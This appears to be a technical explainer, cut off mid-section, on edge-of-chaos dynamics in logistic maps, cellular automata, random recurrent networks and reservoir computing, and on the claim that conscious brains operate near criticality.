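# Edge-of-chaos dynamics in recurrent networks, reservoir computing and deep network initialization

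## Order, chaos and the claim about conscious brains

The edge of chaos is the boundary, in the parameters of a system that changes over time, between dynamics that damp small differences and dynamics that amplify them. Two copies of the system that start in nearly the same state end up behaving alike on the damping side, but on the amplifying side they drift apart until one can no longer be used to predict the other. The phrase dates from the late 1980s, when researchers applied it to cellular automata, which are simple computer models. It is now also applied to artificial neural networks, which many engineers say compute or train best near the boundary. In neuroscience, some researchers claim that the brain operates near the boundary during consciousness and moves away from it in deep sleep or under general anesthesia.

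### Small differences in a changing system

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. The state is the complete list of quantities that the rule needs. For a swinging pendulum, these are its angle and speed; for a simple model of a thousand neurons, they are a thousand activity levels. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. A pendulum hanging straight down is at a stable fixed point, since it comes back to rest there after a small push. Balanced upright, it is at an unstable one. A system can also settle into a cycle, repeating the same few states, or keep changing within bounds and never repeat.

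A system that wanders endlessly is usually also sensitive to small differences. However close two starting states are, the gap between them grows until the two histories have nothing in common. Mathematicians call this chaos. It involves no randomness, since the rule fixes every step exactly, but prediction fails because nobody knows the starting state exactly.

The largest Lyapunov exponent measures this sensitivity as the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states separate. If the initial gap is ε and the exponent is λ, the gap after n steps is roughly ε·e^(λn). The gap shrinks and the system is stable when λ is negative, while the gap grows and the system is chaotic when λ is positive, provided its states stay bounded. At the edge of chaos, λ is zero.

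In a system with one variable and a rule f, each step multiplies a small gap between two states by |f′(x)|, the steepness of f at the current state. The exponent is therefore the long-run average of ln|f′(x)| along the system's path, as Knill (2005) derives from the chain rule in *Lyapunov Exponent*. With many variables, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in each part of the present state changes each part of the next. The system then has as many exponents as variables, one for each independent direction in which states can differ. The largest exponent determines whether small differences grow or shrink in the long run, because almost any small difference lies at least partly along the fastest-growing direction. Since the exponent is an average, a gap can shrink on some steps in a chaotic system and grow on some steps in a stable one. The exponent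 describes only small gaps, because a gap stops growing once the two states are as far apart as the system's bounds allow.

### The logistic map

The standard example is the logistic map, x → r·x·(1−x), where the variable x lies between 0 and 1 and the parameter r between 0 and 4. Biologists have used it as a crude model of a population, where x is the population's size relative to the largest possible one and r is the strength of its growth. The long-run behavior of x depends on r.

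| r | Long-run behavior | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls to 0 | −0.69 |
| 2.5 | settles at 0.6 | −0.69 |
| 3 | still settles, but very slowly | 0 |
| 3.2 | alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80 | −0.92 |
| 3.56995 | never repeats; onset of chaos | 0 |
| 3.83 | cycles through three values | negative |
| 4 | chaotic | +0.69 |

Between r = 1 and r = 3 the population settles at the fixed point 1 − 1/r, where the exponent is ln|2 − r|. Above 3 that point is unstable, and the population settles into a cycle of two values. The cycle's length doubles to four at about r = 3.449 and to eight at about 3.544, and it keeps doubling over ranges of r that are each roughly 4.67 times shorter than the one before. Infinitely many doublings occur before r reaches about 3.57. Most values of r above that point give chaos, though short cycles return in narrow windows, such as the one around 3.83.

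At r = 4 the exponent has an exact value. The slope of the rule is 4 − 8x, so a step can do anything from nearly erasing a small gap (around x = 0.5) to multiplying it by four (near 0 or 1). Knill finds the average by changing coordinates, which turns the curve into a tent of two straight lines with slopes 2 and −2 without altering the exponent. On the tent every step doubles a small gap, so for almost every starting point the exponent is ln 2, about 0.69. Two populations that differ by one millionth therefore differ by something of order one after about 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A gap of 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, takes 53 steps to grow that large.

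At r ≈ 3.57 the exponent is zero, but the gap between two states can still grow. *Nonextensivity*, a study of this map and of larger physical systems, describes this growth as a power law, with the gap increasing at most in proportion to about the 1.32 power of elapsed time. A thousand steps can therefore enlarge a small gap about nine thousand times. At r = 4, a thousand steps would double it a thousand times if it had room to grow.

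The edge of chaos requires chaos on one side as well as a zero exponent. At r = 3 the exponent is zero, but it is negative on either side because the map passes from one orderly regime to another. The logistic map can be exactly at the edge of chaos even though it has only one variable, no network and no task.

### Phase transitions and critical points

Physicists describe such a change as a phase transition, a passage from one phase to another. A phase is a range of conditions over which a system behaves in one characteristic way. Some transitions are abrupt, as when ice at its melting point turns into a liquid with a different density, with nothing in between. Others are continuous, as when iron's magnetism fades smoothly to nothing as the metal warms toward about 770 °C. A critical point is a parameter value at which a system passes continuously from one phase to another and its response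 to small changes is largest. Iron near 770 °C, for example, reacts very strongly to a weak outside magnet. Systems near a critical point also tend to show correlations between distant parts, slow recovery from disturbances, and fluctuations of every size, whose frequency follows a power law in size. Such a transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system and is slightly blurred in a finite one.

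The onset of chaos can be a critical point, but many critical points don't involve chaos, such as the temperature at which iron loses its ferromagnetism. Calling a system "critical" therefore doesn't specify which two phases the critical point separates, and much of the confusion in the literature on brains and networks comes from this ambiguity.

### Networks with and without loops

An artificial neural network is a collection of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a fixed curve to get its activity. In a recurrent network the connections form loops, so the activity at one moment is part of the input at the next: x(t+1) = φ(W·x(t) + u(t)), where x is the list of activities, W the matrix of weights, φ the curve and u the external input. The network is therefore a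 dynamical system, with a state that evolves in time and a largest Lyapunov exponent. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is also full of loops, so theorists often use recurrent networks as simplified models of it.

A feedforward network has no loops, so an input passes through it once, with each layer computing its activity from the layer before. Researchers who study deep networks still call such a network ordered if two nearly identical inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and chaotic if they become less alike. In this usage, depth plays the role that time plays in a recurrent network.

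### Cellular automata and the first evidence

The physicist Norman Packard coined the phrase "edge of chaos" and put it in the title of a 1988 paper on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states. All the cells update together by one fixed rule, a table that lists a cell's next state for every possible pattern of states in its neighborhood.

Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, arranged such rules by the fraction of entries in the table that lead to anything other than one chosen "quiescent" state. In a ring of 128 cells with four states each, activity died out or froze within a few steps when this fraction was low. At 0.75, the top of the range, the pattern looked random after one step. The time a pattern took to settle down rose to almost 1,000 steps at 0.45 and about 12,000 at 0.50, then fell to about ten at 0.65. The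 rules with long settling times also produced small structures that traveled around the ring and collided. Langton reasoned that any computation must store, transmit and modify information. Frozen patterns cannot transmit it, and in random-looking ones it soon decays into noise, so he proposed that computation arises near the transition between the two. He likened this transition to the one between solid and fluid. In his larger survey of two-dimensional grids, the disorder of the patterns jumped abruptly, as in melting, which makes the transition a doubtful example of a critical point.

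Langton's survey compared rules without testing whether they could compute anything. Packard tested this by using a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in each generation and recombines and mutates them, to breed rules for a counting task. A row of cells starts as a mixture of 0s and 1s and must end up all 1s if the 1s were in the majority, and all 0s otherwise. The task is hard because a cell's next state depends only on itself and three neighbors on each side. The bred rules clustered where Langton's number was about 0.23 and 0.83, close to the transitions to chaos that Packard had located at 0.25 and 0.80. There are two transitions because exchanging 0s and 1s mirrors the whole range. Packard concluded that evolution selects rules near the transition when a task demands complex computation.

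Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* and got a different result. In each of 30 separate runs, they bred a population of 100 rules for 100 generations. Of the 3,000 final rules, five lay in the regions that had held about two thirds of Packard's, according to *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, a shorter paper by the same three authors on the same work. The rest clustered on either side of one half, around 0.43 and 0.57.

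The counting task treats 0s and 1s alike, so a rule whose table contains more 0s than 1s will sometimes reduce the number of 1s when it should increase it, and will get some starting patterns wrong. A good rule for this task therefore needs a value of Langton's number near one half, whatever happens at the transitions between order and chaos. The best rule that Mitchell and colleagues tested, which Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed by hand, has a value of exactly one half. One half is the middle of the range where the average rule is chaotic, but this rule is not chaotic. Langton's number describes averages over many rules, and a single rule can behave quite differently.

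Mitchell and colleagues refuted the strong claim that every rule capable of complex computation must lie near the transition, and undermined the only published experiment linking Langton's number to computing ability. However, they could not obtain all of Packard's settings, and could only guess that extra sources of randomness in his procedure had produced the clustering. They wrote that their results "do not disprove" a looser link between computation and phase transitions, and complained that nobody had stated one precisely enough to test.

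The idea still spread. Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, traces it from cellular automata to reservoir computing, a technique in which engineers leave a recurrent network's connections fixed and train only a readout from its activity. Many papers in that field assume that the network works best at the edge, but Carroll disputes this as a general rule. He also prefers the term "edge of stability" for some of these networks, because their activity grows without limit instead of becoming chaotic when their Lyapunov exponent turns positive.

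### The claim about brains, and the question

Toker and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*, concluded from cortical recordings that the cortex's electrical activity is near the boundary between stability and chaos in conscious states and moves away from it during unconsciousness. The 2014 "entropic brain" paper, which *The entropic brain today* revisits, made the slightly different hypothesis that normal waking brain dynamics are just short of full criticality. In *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, Erdi and Ribeiro (2026) describe the broader idea that brains operate near some critical state as "influential, yet continuously debated".

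Part of the difficulty is that "critical state" can refer to different things. Erdi and Ribeiro give the example of a state between ordered stability and disordered chaos. Quanta Magazine's *Do Brains Operate at a Tipping Point?* reports on experiments with anesthetized rats in which the critical point separated synchronous from incoherent firing. The original critical-brain hypothesis had placed it between low and high activity. Neither is the boundary between stable and chaotic dynamics, and a brain could in principle be near one of these boundaries and far from another. Deep feedforward networks add a boundary defined by how activity changes from layer to layer.

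Conscious brains may operate near an edge of chaos, and artificial networks may work best near one. This may be one property or several that share a name. If it is one property, there is a short argument, with four premises, that an artificial network at its edge has something that matters to consciousness in brains.

1. Conscious brains operate near the edge of chaos, and brains that lose consciousness move away from it.
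2. Some artificial networks also operate at or near an edge of chaos, because their designers put them there or because training brings them there.
3. The edge of chaos in those networks is the same property as the edge of chaos in conscious brains.
4. That property helps to make a brain conscious and does not merely accompany consciousness.

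## How random recurrent networks become chaotic, and how input suppresses the chaos

The best-understood edge of chaos in a recurrent network is in a model that the physicists Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers published in 1988. Its connections are random and fixed, and the gain g sets their strength. Without input, the network's activity dies out when g is below 1 and becomes chaotic when g is above 1. Since then, neuroscientists have used the model to study irregular brain activity, and engineers have trained networks of the same kind to perform tasks. Input can make a chaotic network stable without any change to its connections.

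### The model

The network has N units. Unit i has an activation x_i, which stands for the total current reaching a neuron, and an output tanh(x_i), which stands for the neuron's firing rate above or below a baseline. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is almost a straight line of slope 1 near zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. The activations follow the equation

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij·tanh(x_j),

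where J_ij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. The term −x_i is a leak, which makes the activation of an isolated unit decay to zero. One unit of time is the time constant of this decay, roughly 10 milliseconds if the units represent neurons.

Each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance g²/N. This happens once, before the network runs, so the network's later behavior is deterministic. Dividing by N keeps the total input to a unit at about the same size however large the network is.

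The result depends on the weight from unit j to unit i being independent of the weight from i to j. *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (Crisanti and Sompolinsky, 2018) explains that if the two weights were always equal, the network would have an energy that fell until the activity reached a fixed point, like a ball rolling downhill with friction. With unequal weights no such energy exists, and the activity can cycle or become chaotic.

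### Why silence becomes unstable at g = 1

The state in which every activation is zero is always a fixed point. Theorists call it silence, although it represents neurons firing steadily at their baseline rate. To test whether it is stable, one can replace tanh(x) with x, which is accurate for tiny activations and gives dx/dt = −x + J·x.

This simpler system's behavior depends on the eigenvalues of J, which describe how J stretches and rotates certain patterns of activity. For a large random matrix of this kind, the eigenvalues fill a disk of radius g in the complex plane. A pattern whose eigenvalue has real part a grows at the rate a − 1, since the leak subtracts 1, and a negative rate means the pattern decays. The largest real part is g, so the fastest growth rate is g − 1.

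At g = 0.5 this rate is −0.5, and less than 1% of the disturbance is left after ten time constants. At g = 1 the feedback through the connections exactly offsets the leak. At g = 1.5 the rate is +0.5, which would make the disturbance about 150 times larger after ten time constants, but the tanh curve flattens and stops the growth once the activations are no longer small.

### Dynamic mean-field theory

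The linear calculation shows when the network leaves its silent state, but not what it does next. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers used dynamic mean-field theory to find out. Physicists had developed this method for spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact with random strengths. The 1988 paper appeared in a journal with tight page limits and left out most of the derivation, as Helias and Dahmen (2019) point out in *Statistical field theory for neural networks*. Crisanti and Sompolinsky published a full version thirty years later, starting from their unpublished 1988 manuscript.

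The theory begins with the input that one unit receives from all the others, Σ_j J_ij·tanh(x_j). This is a sum of very many terms, each multiplied by its own random weight, and such a sum follows a normal distribution when N is large. The theory therefore replaces it with a random signal η(t), which leaves a single equation for a typical unit:

dx/dt = −x + η(t).

The signal η must have the same statistics as the input it replaces. Its mean is zero, so its autocorrelation, the average product of its values at two times separated by a lag τ, describes it completely. Each of the N weights has a mean square of g²/N, so the autocorrelation of η is g²·C(τ), where C(τ) is the average of tanh(x(t))·tanh(x(t+τ)). Because C depends on x, and x depends on η, the solution has to be self-consistent, meaning that a signal with this autocorrelation makes the unit produce outputs with the autocorrelation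 assumed at the start.

To find such a solution, let Δ(τ) be the autocorrelation of the activation x. The equation for the typical unit implies that

d²Δ/dτ² = Δ − g²·C.

Because x is also normally distributed, C at any lag is a known function of Δ at that lag and of Δ(0), so Δ is the only unknown function in the equation. The equation has the form of Newton's law for a ball rolling without friction on a curved track, where Δ is the ball's position, τ is time and the right-hand side is the force. The ball starts at rest at Δ(0) and can never move farther from zero than that, because no signal correlates more strongly with a delayed copy of itself than with itself.

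When g is below 1, the only possible solution is a ball that stays at zero, which is silence. When g is slightly above 1, the track can have a hilltop at zero with a valley on either side. Its height near the onset is about −(g−1)²·Δ²/6 + Δ⁴/6. What happens then depends on where the ball starts:

- If it rests at the bottom of a valley, Δ never changes, and every unit is frozen at some nonzero activation.
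- If it rolls back and forth, Δ is periodic, and the network repeats a cycle.
- If it starts exactly level with the hilltop, it crosses the valley and climbs toward the top ever more slowly without arriving. Δ then fades to zero, so each unit fluctuates irregularly and its activity gradually loses all relation to its past.

All of these satisfy the equation, but Crisanti and Sompolinsky show that the frozen and cycling solutions are unstable for every g above 1, so a large network ends up with the fading solution. Close to the onset, this solution is Δ(τ) ≈ (g−1)/cosh((g−1)·τ/√3). As g falls to 1, the variance of the fluctuations shrinks smoothly to zero, while the time over which correlations decay, √3/(g−1), grows without limit.

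A smoothly vanishing variance and a diverging time scale are typical of a critical point. In *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks*, Kadmon (2024) writes that the transition has many features of a continuous phase transition, but cautions that the usual classification doesn't strictly apply because these networks are never in equilibrium. The infinite network goes directly from silence to chaos, whereas the logistic map first passes through infinitely many cycles, each twice as long as the last.

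### The exponent from two copies of the network

Fading correlations suggest chaos without proving it. The proof uses two copies of the network with the same weights and almost the same starting state. While the copies agree, the correlation between them equals Δ(τ). If they drift apart it falls below Δ(τ), and the largest Lyapunov exponent follows from how fast a tiny shortfall grows. That calculation leads to an equation familiar from quantum mechanics:

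−ψ″(τ) + W(τ)·ψ(τ) = E·ψ(τ).

Here W(τ) is 1 minus g² times the average of tanh′(x(t))·tanh′(x(t+τ)), where tanh′ is the derivative of tanh. The largest Lyapunov exponent is λ = −1 + √(1 − E₀), where E₀ is the lowest value of E for which the equation has a solution.

Below g = 1, all units are silent and every slope is 1. W is then the constant 1 − g², which is also the value of E₀, so λ = g − 1, in agreement with the simpler calculation. Above g = 1, we can find the sign of E₀ without solving the equation. The slope of Δ(τ) is a solution with E = 0. It is positive before lag zero and negative after it, so it crosses zero once. In equations of this type, the solution with the lowest E never crosses zero, so E₀ must be below 0. λ is therefore positive, and the network is chaotic.

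Crisanti and Sompolinsky find that λ ≈ (g−1)²/2 near the onset of chaos, so the exponent falls to zero much faster than the decay rate of correlations as g approaches 1.

| g | Growth rate of a disturbance to silence | Decay time of correlations | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Time for a tiny gap to grow 2.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 173 | 0.00005 | 20,000 |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 35 | 0.00125 | 800 |
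| 1.1 | 0.1 | 17 | 0.005 | 200 |

The times are in units of the time constant. At g = 1.1, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, a unit's activity stops resembling its own past after about 0.2 seconds, but a small difference between two copies of the network takes 2 seconds to grow 2.7-fold. Activity can therefore be irregular but only very weakly chaotic. Far above the onset of chaos, the Lyapunov exponent still grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of g.

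### Spontaneous chaos and ongoing brain activity

A network that receives no time-varying input is called autonomous, and its activity is called spontaneous. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, simulated 1,000 units at g = 1.5 with no input. The firing rates fluctuated irregularly and much more slowly than the 10-millisecond time constant. Their power spectrum, which shows how much of the fluctuation occurs at each frequency, was broad, peaked at zero frequency and fell exponentially at high frequencies. The spectrum of a stable network driven by random noise falls less steeply, as a power law.

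Activity like this is attractive as a model of the cortex because it could explain why neurons there fire irregularly. As Kadmon describes it, a neuron removed from brain tissue and given a constant current responds predictably, but the same kind of neuron inside a working network fires irregularly. The irregularity apparently comes from the network. Rajan and colleagues add that each neuron sums many inputs, so independent noise in them should cancel out, yet the irregular activity persists. In the 1988 model, the weights are large enough, at about g/√N each, that the sum of N fluctuating inputs doesn't average away. Deterministic units can then keep one another fluctuating without any source of noise.

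The model omits many features of real neurons. Its units have smooth firing rates instead of brief spikes, and a single unit can excite some of its targets and inhibit others, which most real neurons don't do. Researchers disagree about whether networks of spiking neurons have the same transition to chaos. Rajan and colleagues note that spiking models with strong, balanced excitation and inhibition can be chaotic, but that their fluctuations have a fairly flat spectrum, unlike the slow fluctuations in the rate model.

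The model is hard to test against neural recordings. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026) uses dynamic mean-field theory to predict how many independent patterns of activity a random network should show in a recording of limited length. The prediction was consistent with recordings from primate motor cortex, and matched them better than a prediction that treats the neurons as independent. But a reaching movement lasts about one second and cortical activity stays correlated for about a tenth of a second, so a recording contains only around ten independent samples. With so few samples, the predicted number of patterns is low and barely depends on the network's parameters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this measure cannot distinguish random wiring from structured wiring, so the agreement is weak evidence that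 the cortex is a random chaotic network.

Chaos in the network also doesn't necessarily make a single unit unpredictable. Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon (2026), in *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced tanh with the error function, another smooth S-shaped curve. They proved that, in an infinite network, the exact past of one unit then determines its entire future, even though the largest Lyapunov exponent is positive. This fails with tanh, which is slightly less smooth in a precise mathematical sense. If the record of the unit's past has limited resolution, the time over which prediction works grows only as the logarithm of the number of details resolved. Yadav and colleagues stress that chaos and the predictability of a single unit are logically independent, because the exponent describes how a small disturbance to the whole network grows, while their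 result concerns what can be inferred from one unit's undisturbed history.

### Extensive chaos and the full Lyapunov spectrum

The N exponents of a network of N units make up its Lyapunov spectrum, and the 1988 paper listed calculating the full spectrum as an open problem. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott computed it numerically in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020). When they plotted the exponents from largest to smallest against their rank divided by N, networks of different sizes gave the same curve. If a tenth of the directions are unstable in a network of 1,000 units, a tenth are also unstable in one of 10,000.

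Physicists call such chaos extensive because its amount grows in proportion to the size of the system. Extensive chaos is expected in a large system made of weakly interacting parts, such as a fluid in a big container, because each part adds its own chaos to the total. It is less obvious in the 1988 model, where every unit connects to every other and the network has no such parts.

Engelken and colleagues also used the spectrum to estimate the network's entropy rate and the dimension of its attractor. The entropy rate is the speed at which the dynamics make initially undetectable differences between states detectable, and the sum of the positive exponents estimates it. The attractor is the set of states that the network keeps visiting once it has settled down. They estimated its dimension by counting how many exponents, added from the largest downward, bring the sum to zero, because a small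 volume with that many dimensions neither grows nor shrinks on average. Both quantities are zero at g = 1, rise when g exceeds 1, and are proportional to N. The attractor's dimension never exceeds a tenth of N, so a chaotic network of 1,000 units moves within a set of at most 100 dimensions.

*Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, October 2026) derives the full spectrum for infinitely large networks by counting how many exponents lie below any chosen number s. Clark first lowers every exponent by s by shrinking small differences in the network's state by a fixed factor at each time step. Directions whose exponents were below s now decay and the others grow, so the decaying directions are the ones to count. Clark proves that their number can be calculated from the linearized network's response one step after a small push. Finally, Clark adds one unit to a large network and requires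 it to behave like the rest, which reduces the calculation to a problem about a single unit.

The results match the known formulas for the silent state and the largest exponent, and they agree closely with simulations of 4,096-unit networks at g = 3 and g = 5. Clark's main unproved assumption is that two mathematical limits, one of them infinite network size, can be taken in either order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the first version of the derivation on its own in 100 minutes. Clark then found a clearer derivation with the help of that model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

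### How input removes chaos

A driven network receives input that changes over time, so its activity keeps changing even if the network is stable, and irregular activity is no longer a sign of chaos. The test is again to compare two copies, this time with the same weights and input. If the exponent is negative, the copies' activity comes to depend only on the input they have received, but if it is positive, the same input can produce different activity.

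Rajan and colleagues applied an oscillating input to their network, with a different random phase for each unit. At g = 1.5 and a frequency of 4 Hz, an input of amplitude 0.04 added a regular oscillation to the chaotic fluctuations. An input of amplitude 0.2 removed the fluctuations, and each unit's activity became periodic. This amplitude is small compared with the activity the network generates on its own, so the input did more than mask the chaos.

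The effect depended strongly on frequency. With the amplitude held at 0.2, chaotic fluctuations disappeared between 3 and 7 Hz but persisted at lower and higher frequencies. At 20 Hz, the amplitude had to reach 0.44 to remove them. The frequency that suppresses chaos most effectively is roughly twice the inverse of the time over which the spontaneous fluctuations stay correlated, and it rises with g. The spontaneous activity, surprisingly, has no peak at that frequency. Rajan and colleagues predicted that the variability of real neurons' responses should also be lowest for stimuli oscillating at several cycles per second, a range in which many sensory systems operate. They did not expect it to fall to zero, because real neurons have other sources of variability.

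The regular part of the response grew smoothly with the strength of the input. Only the variability around it showed where chaos ended, so an experimenter who averaged the responses over many repetitions would miss the transition.

Constant input can remove chaos too. In the random network that Zhao and colleagues studied, with g = 3, chaos disappeared when the constant inputs to the units had a standard deviation of about 4.15. This happens because strong input pushes units onto the flat parts of the S-shaped curve, where a small change in activation hardly changes the output, so differences pass less easily from unit to unit.

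### Amplification without chaos

Fluctuating input also raises the value of g at which the network becomes chaotic. Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2017), in *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, worked out this effect by adding independent random noise to every unit of the 1988 model. In one of their examples, noise that would make an isolated unit fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.35 moves the transition from g = 1 to g = 1.48. A network with g = 1.3 is therefore chaotic without this noise and stable with it.

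In the rolling-ball picture, the noise gives the ball an initial push, so it no longer starts from rest. Schuecker and colleagues found that chaos begins exactly when the variance of the input a unit receives from the rest of the network equals the variance of its own activation. In principle, one can check this condition by observing the network without disturbing it.

With weak noise, the decay time of correlations no longer diverges at the transition but has a finite peak there. With stronger noise, the peak is much lower and lies inside the chaotic region, so using the slowest fluctuations to locate the edge of chaos would give too high a gain.

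Without input, the silent state becomes unstable at the same gain at which chaos begins, but noise separates the two thresholds. Leaving out the leak term, the eigenvalues of the network's Jacobian at any moment fill a disk of radius g·√⟨tanh′(x)²⟩, where the brackets mean an average over units. Once this radius exceeds 1, the network amplifies some small differences at every moment. In the driven network, this happens at a lower gain than the onset of chaos. Schuecker and colleagues describe the network between these two gains as locally expansive but not chaotic, because some differences grow briefly but any two copies eventually converge.

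This is possible because the directions in which differences grow keep changing. The noise makes the units' activations, and therefore the Jacobian, vary faster. A difference that starts to grow along one direction soon lies largely along others, in which it shrinks. Noise also stabilizes simpler chaotic systems, but it does so by pushing them more often into states where differences shrink. In a very large random network, the radius of the disk is practically constant over time, so the network either always has expanding directions or never does.

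Schuecker and colleagues then measured the network's memory by training a weighted sum of a small share of its units to reconstruct an earlier input signal. Part of this memory is trivial, since every unit retains its own recent input for about one time constant. The rest comes from signals that keep circulating through the connections, and this part was largest in the locally expansive, non-chaotic regime. The best gain was near the start of local amplification for short delays and close to the onset of chaos for longer ones. Total memory fell steeply beyond the onset of chaos.

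This optimum arises because stronger weights carry a signal through the network more effectively but also increase the network's own fluctuations, which mask the signal and push units onto the flat parts of the curve. The result concerns one kind of memory with random noise as input, and other tasks may have a different optimum. It also requires units that change gradually. In networks that update in discrete steps without a leak, the two thresholds coincide, so there is no intermediate regime. Many artificial recurrent networks are of this kind, including x(t+1) = φ(W·x(t) + u(t)).

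### Where the input goes

In these calculations every unit receives input. Takasu and Aoyagi (2024), in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, studied a discrete-time network in which only a fraction p of the units do. At g = 3 and p = 0.6, the exponent falls as the input gets stronger and becomes negative when the input's standard deviation reaches about 20. At p = 0.4 it stays positive however strong the input is. According to their formula, the critical fraction above which strong input can suppress the chaos is about 0.44 at g = 3 and about 0.074 at g = 1.5, where the spontaneous chaos is weaker.

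This happens because a unit's output cannot exceed 1 in size. Very strong input holds the driven units at the ends of the curve, where they no longer transmit small differences. They can still affect the other units, but strengthening the input further doesn't increase that effect. If the undriven units are numerous enough and their connections strong enough, they remain chaotic among themselves. Takasu and Aoyagi also varied how many of the possible connections exist. The critical fraction changed, but only because sparser networks were less chaotic to begin with. Networks with the same largest exponent in their spontaneous activity had the same critical fraction.

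*Input correlations impede suppression of chaos in balanced rate networks* (Engelken, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2022) examines networks in which strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel. In these networks, giving each unit an independent input suppresses chaos far more easily than giving all units the same input, because feedback through the connections cancels most of a shared input but not independent ones.

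Whether a driven network is at the edge of chaos therefore depends on its input as well as its weights. With no input, the 1988 model is at the edge when g = 1. Under the noise in Schuecker and colleagues' example, that network is well inside the stable region, and a network with g = 1.48 is at the edge. If the noise stops, the network with g = 1.48 becomes chaotic, although its connections have not changed. The cortex constantly receives signals from the senses and from other parts of the brain. If a conscious brain is closer to the edge than an unconscious one, the cause could be a change in the effective strength of its connections, in its input, or both.

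## Whether recurrent networks and reservoirs compute best at the edge of chaos

Engineers often recommend setting a recurrent network's connections just below the strength at which the network becomes chaotic. Most of the evidence comes from reservoir computing, in which training changes only the readout and leaves the random recurrent connections unchanged. Researchers can therefore choose the connection strength, measure the largest Lyapunov exponent and test how well a trained readout performs a task. The best strength is close to the edge of chaos for some tasks and networks but far from it for others.

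### A fixed network and a trained readout

Herbert Jaeger introduced a common kind of reservoir, the echo state network, in the early 2000s. The activities x of its N units follow

x(t+1) = tanh(W·x(t) + w·u(t+1)),

where u is the input signal, w a list of random input weights and W the matrix of random recurrent weights. The output is a weighted sum of the activities. To train the network, an engineer runs it on an example input, discards the first stretch, records the activities and calculates the readout weights that bring the output closest to the desired signal. This calculation is a linear regression, which has an exact solution. Training the recurrent weights as well takes many rounds of small adjustments, and Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, give this cost as the reason for inventing reservoir computing. Wolfgang Maass and colleagues independently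 developed a similar scheme, the liquid state machine, whose units are model neurons that communicate by spikes.

A weighted sum cannot compute some simple functions of its inputs. One is XOR, which here is 1 if the present input bit differs from the bit ten steps earlier and 0 if they are the same. For a weighted sum to produce this output, the reservoir has to supply activities that still depend on the old bit and combine it nonlinearly with the new one.

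A reservoir also needs the echo state property, meaning that if two copies start in different states and receive the same input, their activities must converge. Otherwise the activity depends partly on the starting state, and a readout that worked on one run can fail on the next. Legenstein and Maass (2005), in *What makes a dynamical system computationally powerful?*, point out that this essentially requires the network to be in its ordered phase. The largest Lyapunov exponent must be negative, and large differences between the copies must disappear as well as small ones.

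Engineers usually control the dynamics through the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of W. They generate a random matrix and scale it to the radius they want, commonly slightly below 1. For a large random matrix, the radius is close to the gain g. Keeping the radius below 1 is only a rough guide, because input can suppress chaos and give a driven reservoir the echo state property at a radius above 1.

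### Memory and nonlinear processing

Jaeger also devised the standard measure of a reservoir's memory. The input is a sequence of independent random numbers, and for each delay k a separate readout tries to reproduce the input from k steps earlier. Its score is

MC_k = cov²(u(t−k), y_k(t)) / (σ²(u)·σ²(y_k)),

where y_k is the output of that readout, cov the covariance and σ² the variance. This is the squared correlation between the output and the old input, so it is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for none. The memory capacity is the sum of the scores over all delays. It cannot exceed N, because the readouts have only N signals to combine.

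A recurrent network that remembers its inputs well tends to be poor at nonlinear processing, and vice versa. When the input is weak, units stay on the nearly straight part of the tanh curve, and each activity is close to a weighted sum of past inputs. A linear readout can recover individual inputs from these sums, but it can only produce another weighted sum, so it cannot compute XOR. Stronger input pushes units onto the curved part of tanh, which creates the products of inputs that XOR requires but also distorts the record of each input.

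*Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (Matsumura and Haga, 2025) shows this trade-off between memory and nonlinear computation in echo state networks. With weak input, the network could recall a bit from 30 steps earlier but scored zero on XOR with a delay of ten steps. With stronger input, it performed XOR well, but its recall over 30 steps dropped to zero.

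### Why the edge should help

A readout can respond to an earlier input only if that input still affects the reservoir's activity. Legenstein and Maass call this requirement separation, meaning that two input streams that differed in the past should leave the network in different states. It competes with fading memory, the requirement that the state depend only on a limited stretch of recent input.

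Deep in the ordered phase, a network has fading memory but little separation. If its largest Lyapunov exponent is −0.9 per step, a small difference shrinks to about a ten-thousandth of its size in ten steps. A chaotic network has plenty of separation, but it also amplifies tiny differences in the starting state, which the readout cannot distinguish from differences caused by the input. Just below the edge, differences in the input last a long time, and irrelevant differences still die out eventually. With an exponent of −0.08, about 45% of a small difference remains after ten steps.

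By this reasoning, the edge is a compromise between two needs. The best compromise may not lie exactly at an exponent of zero, and a task that needs little memory could favor a network well inside the ordered phase.

### Threshold units and parity

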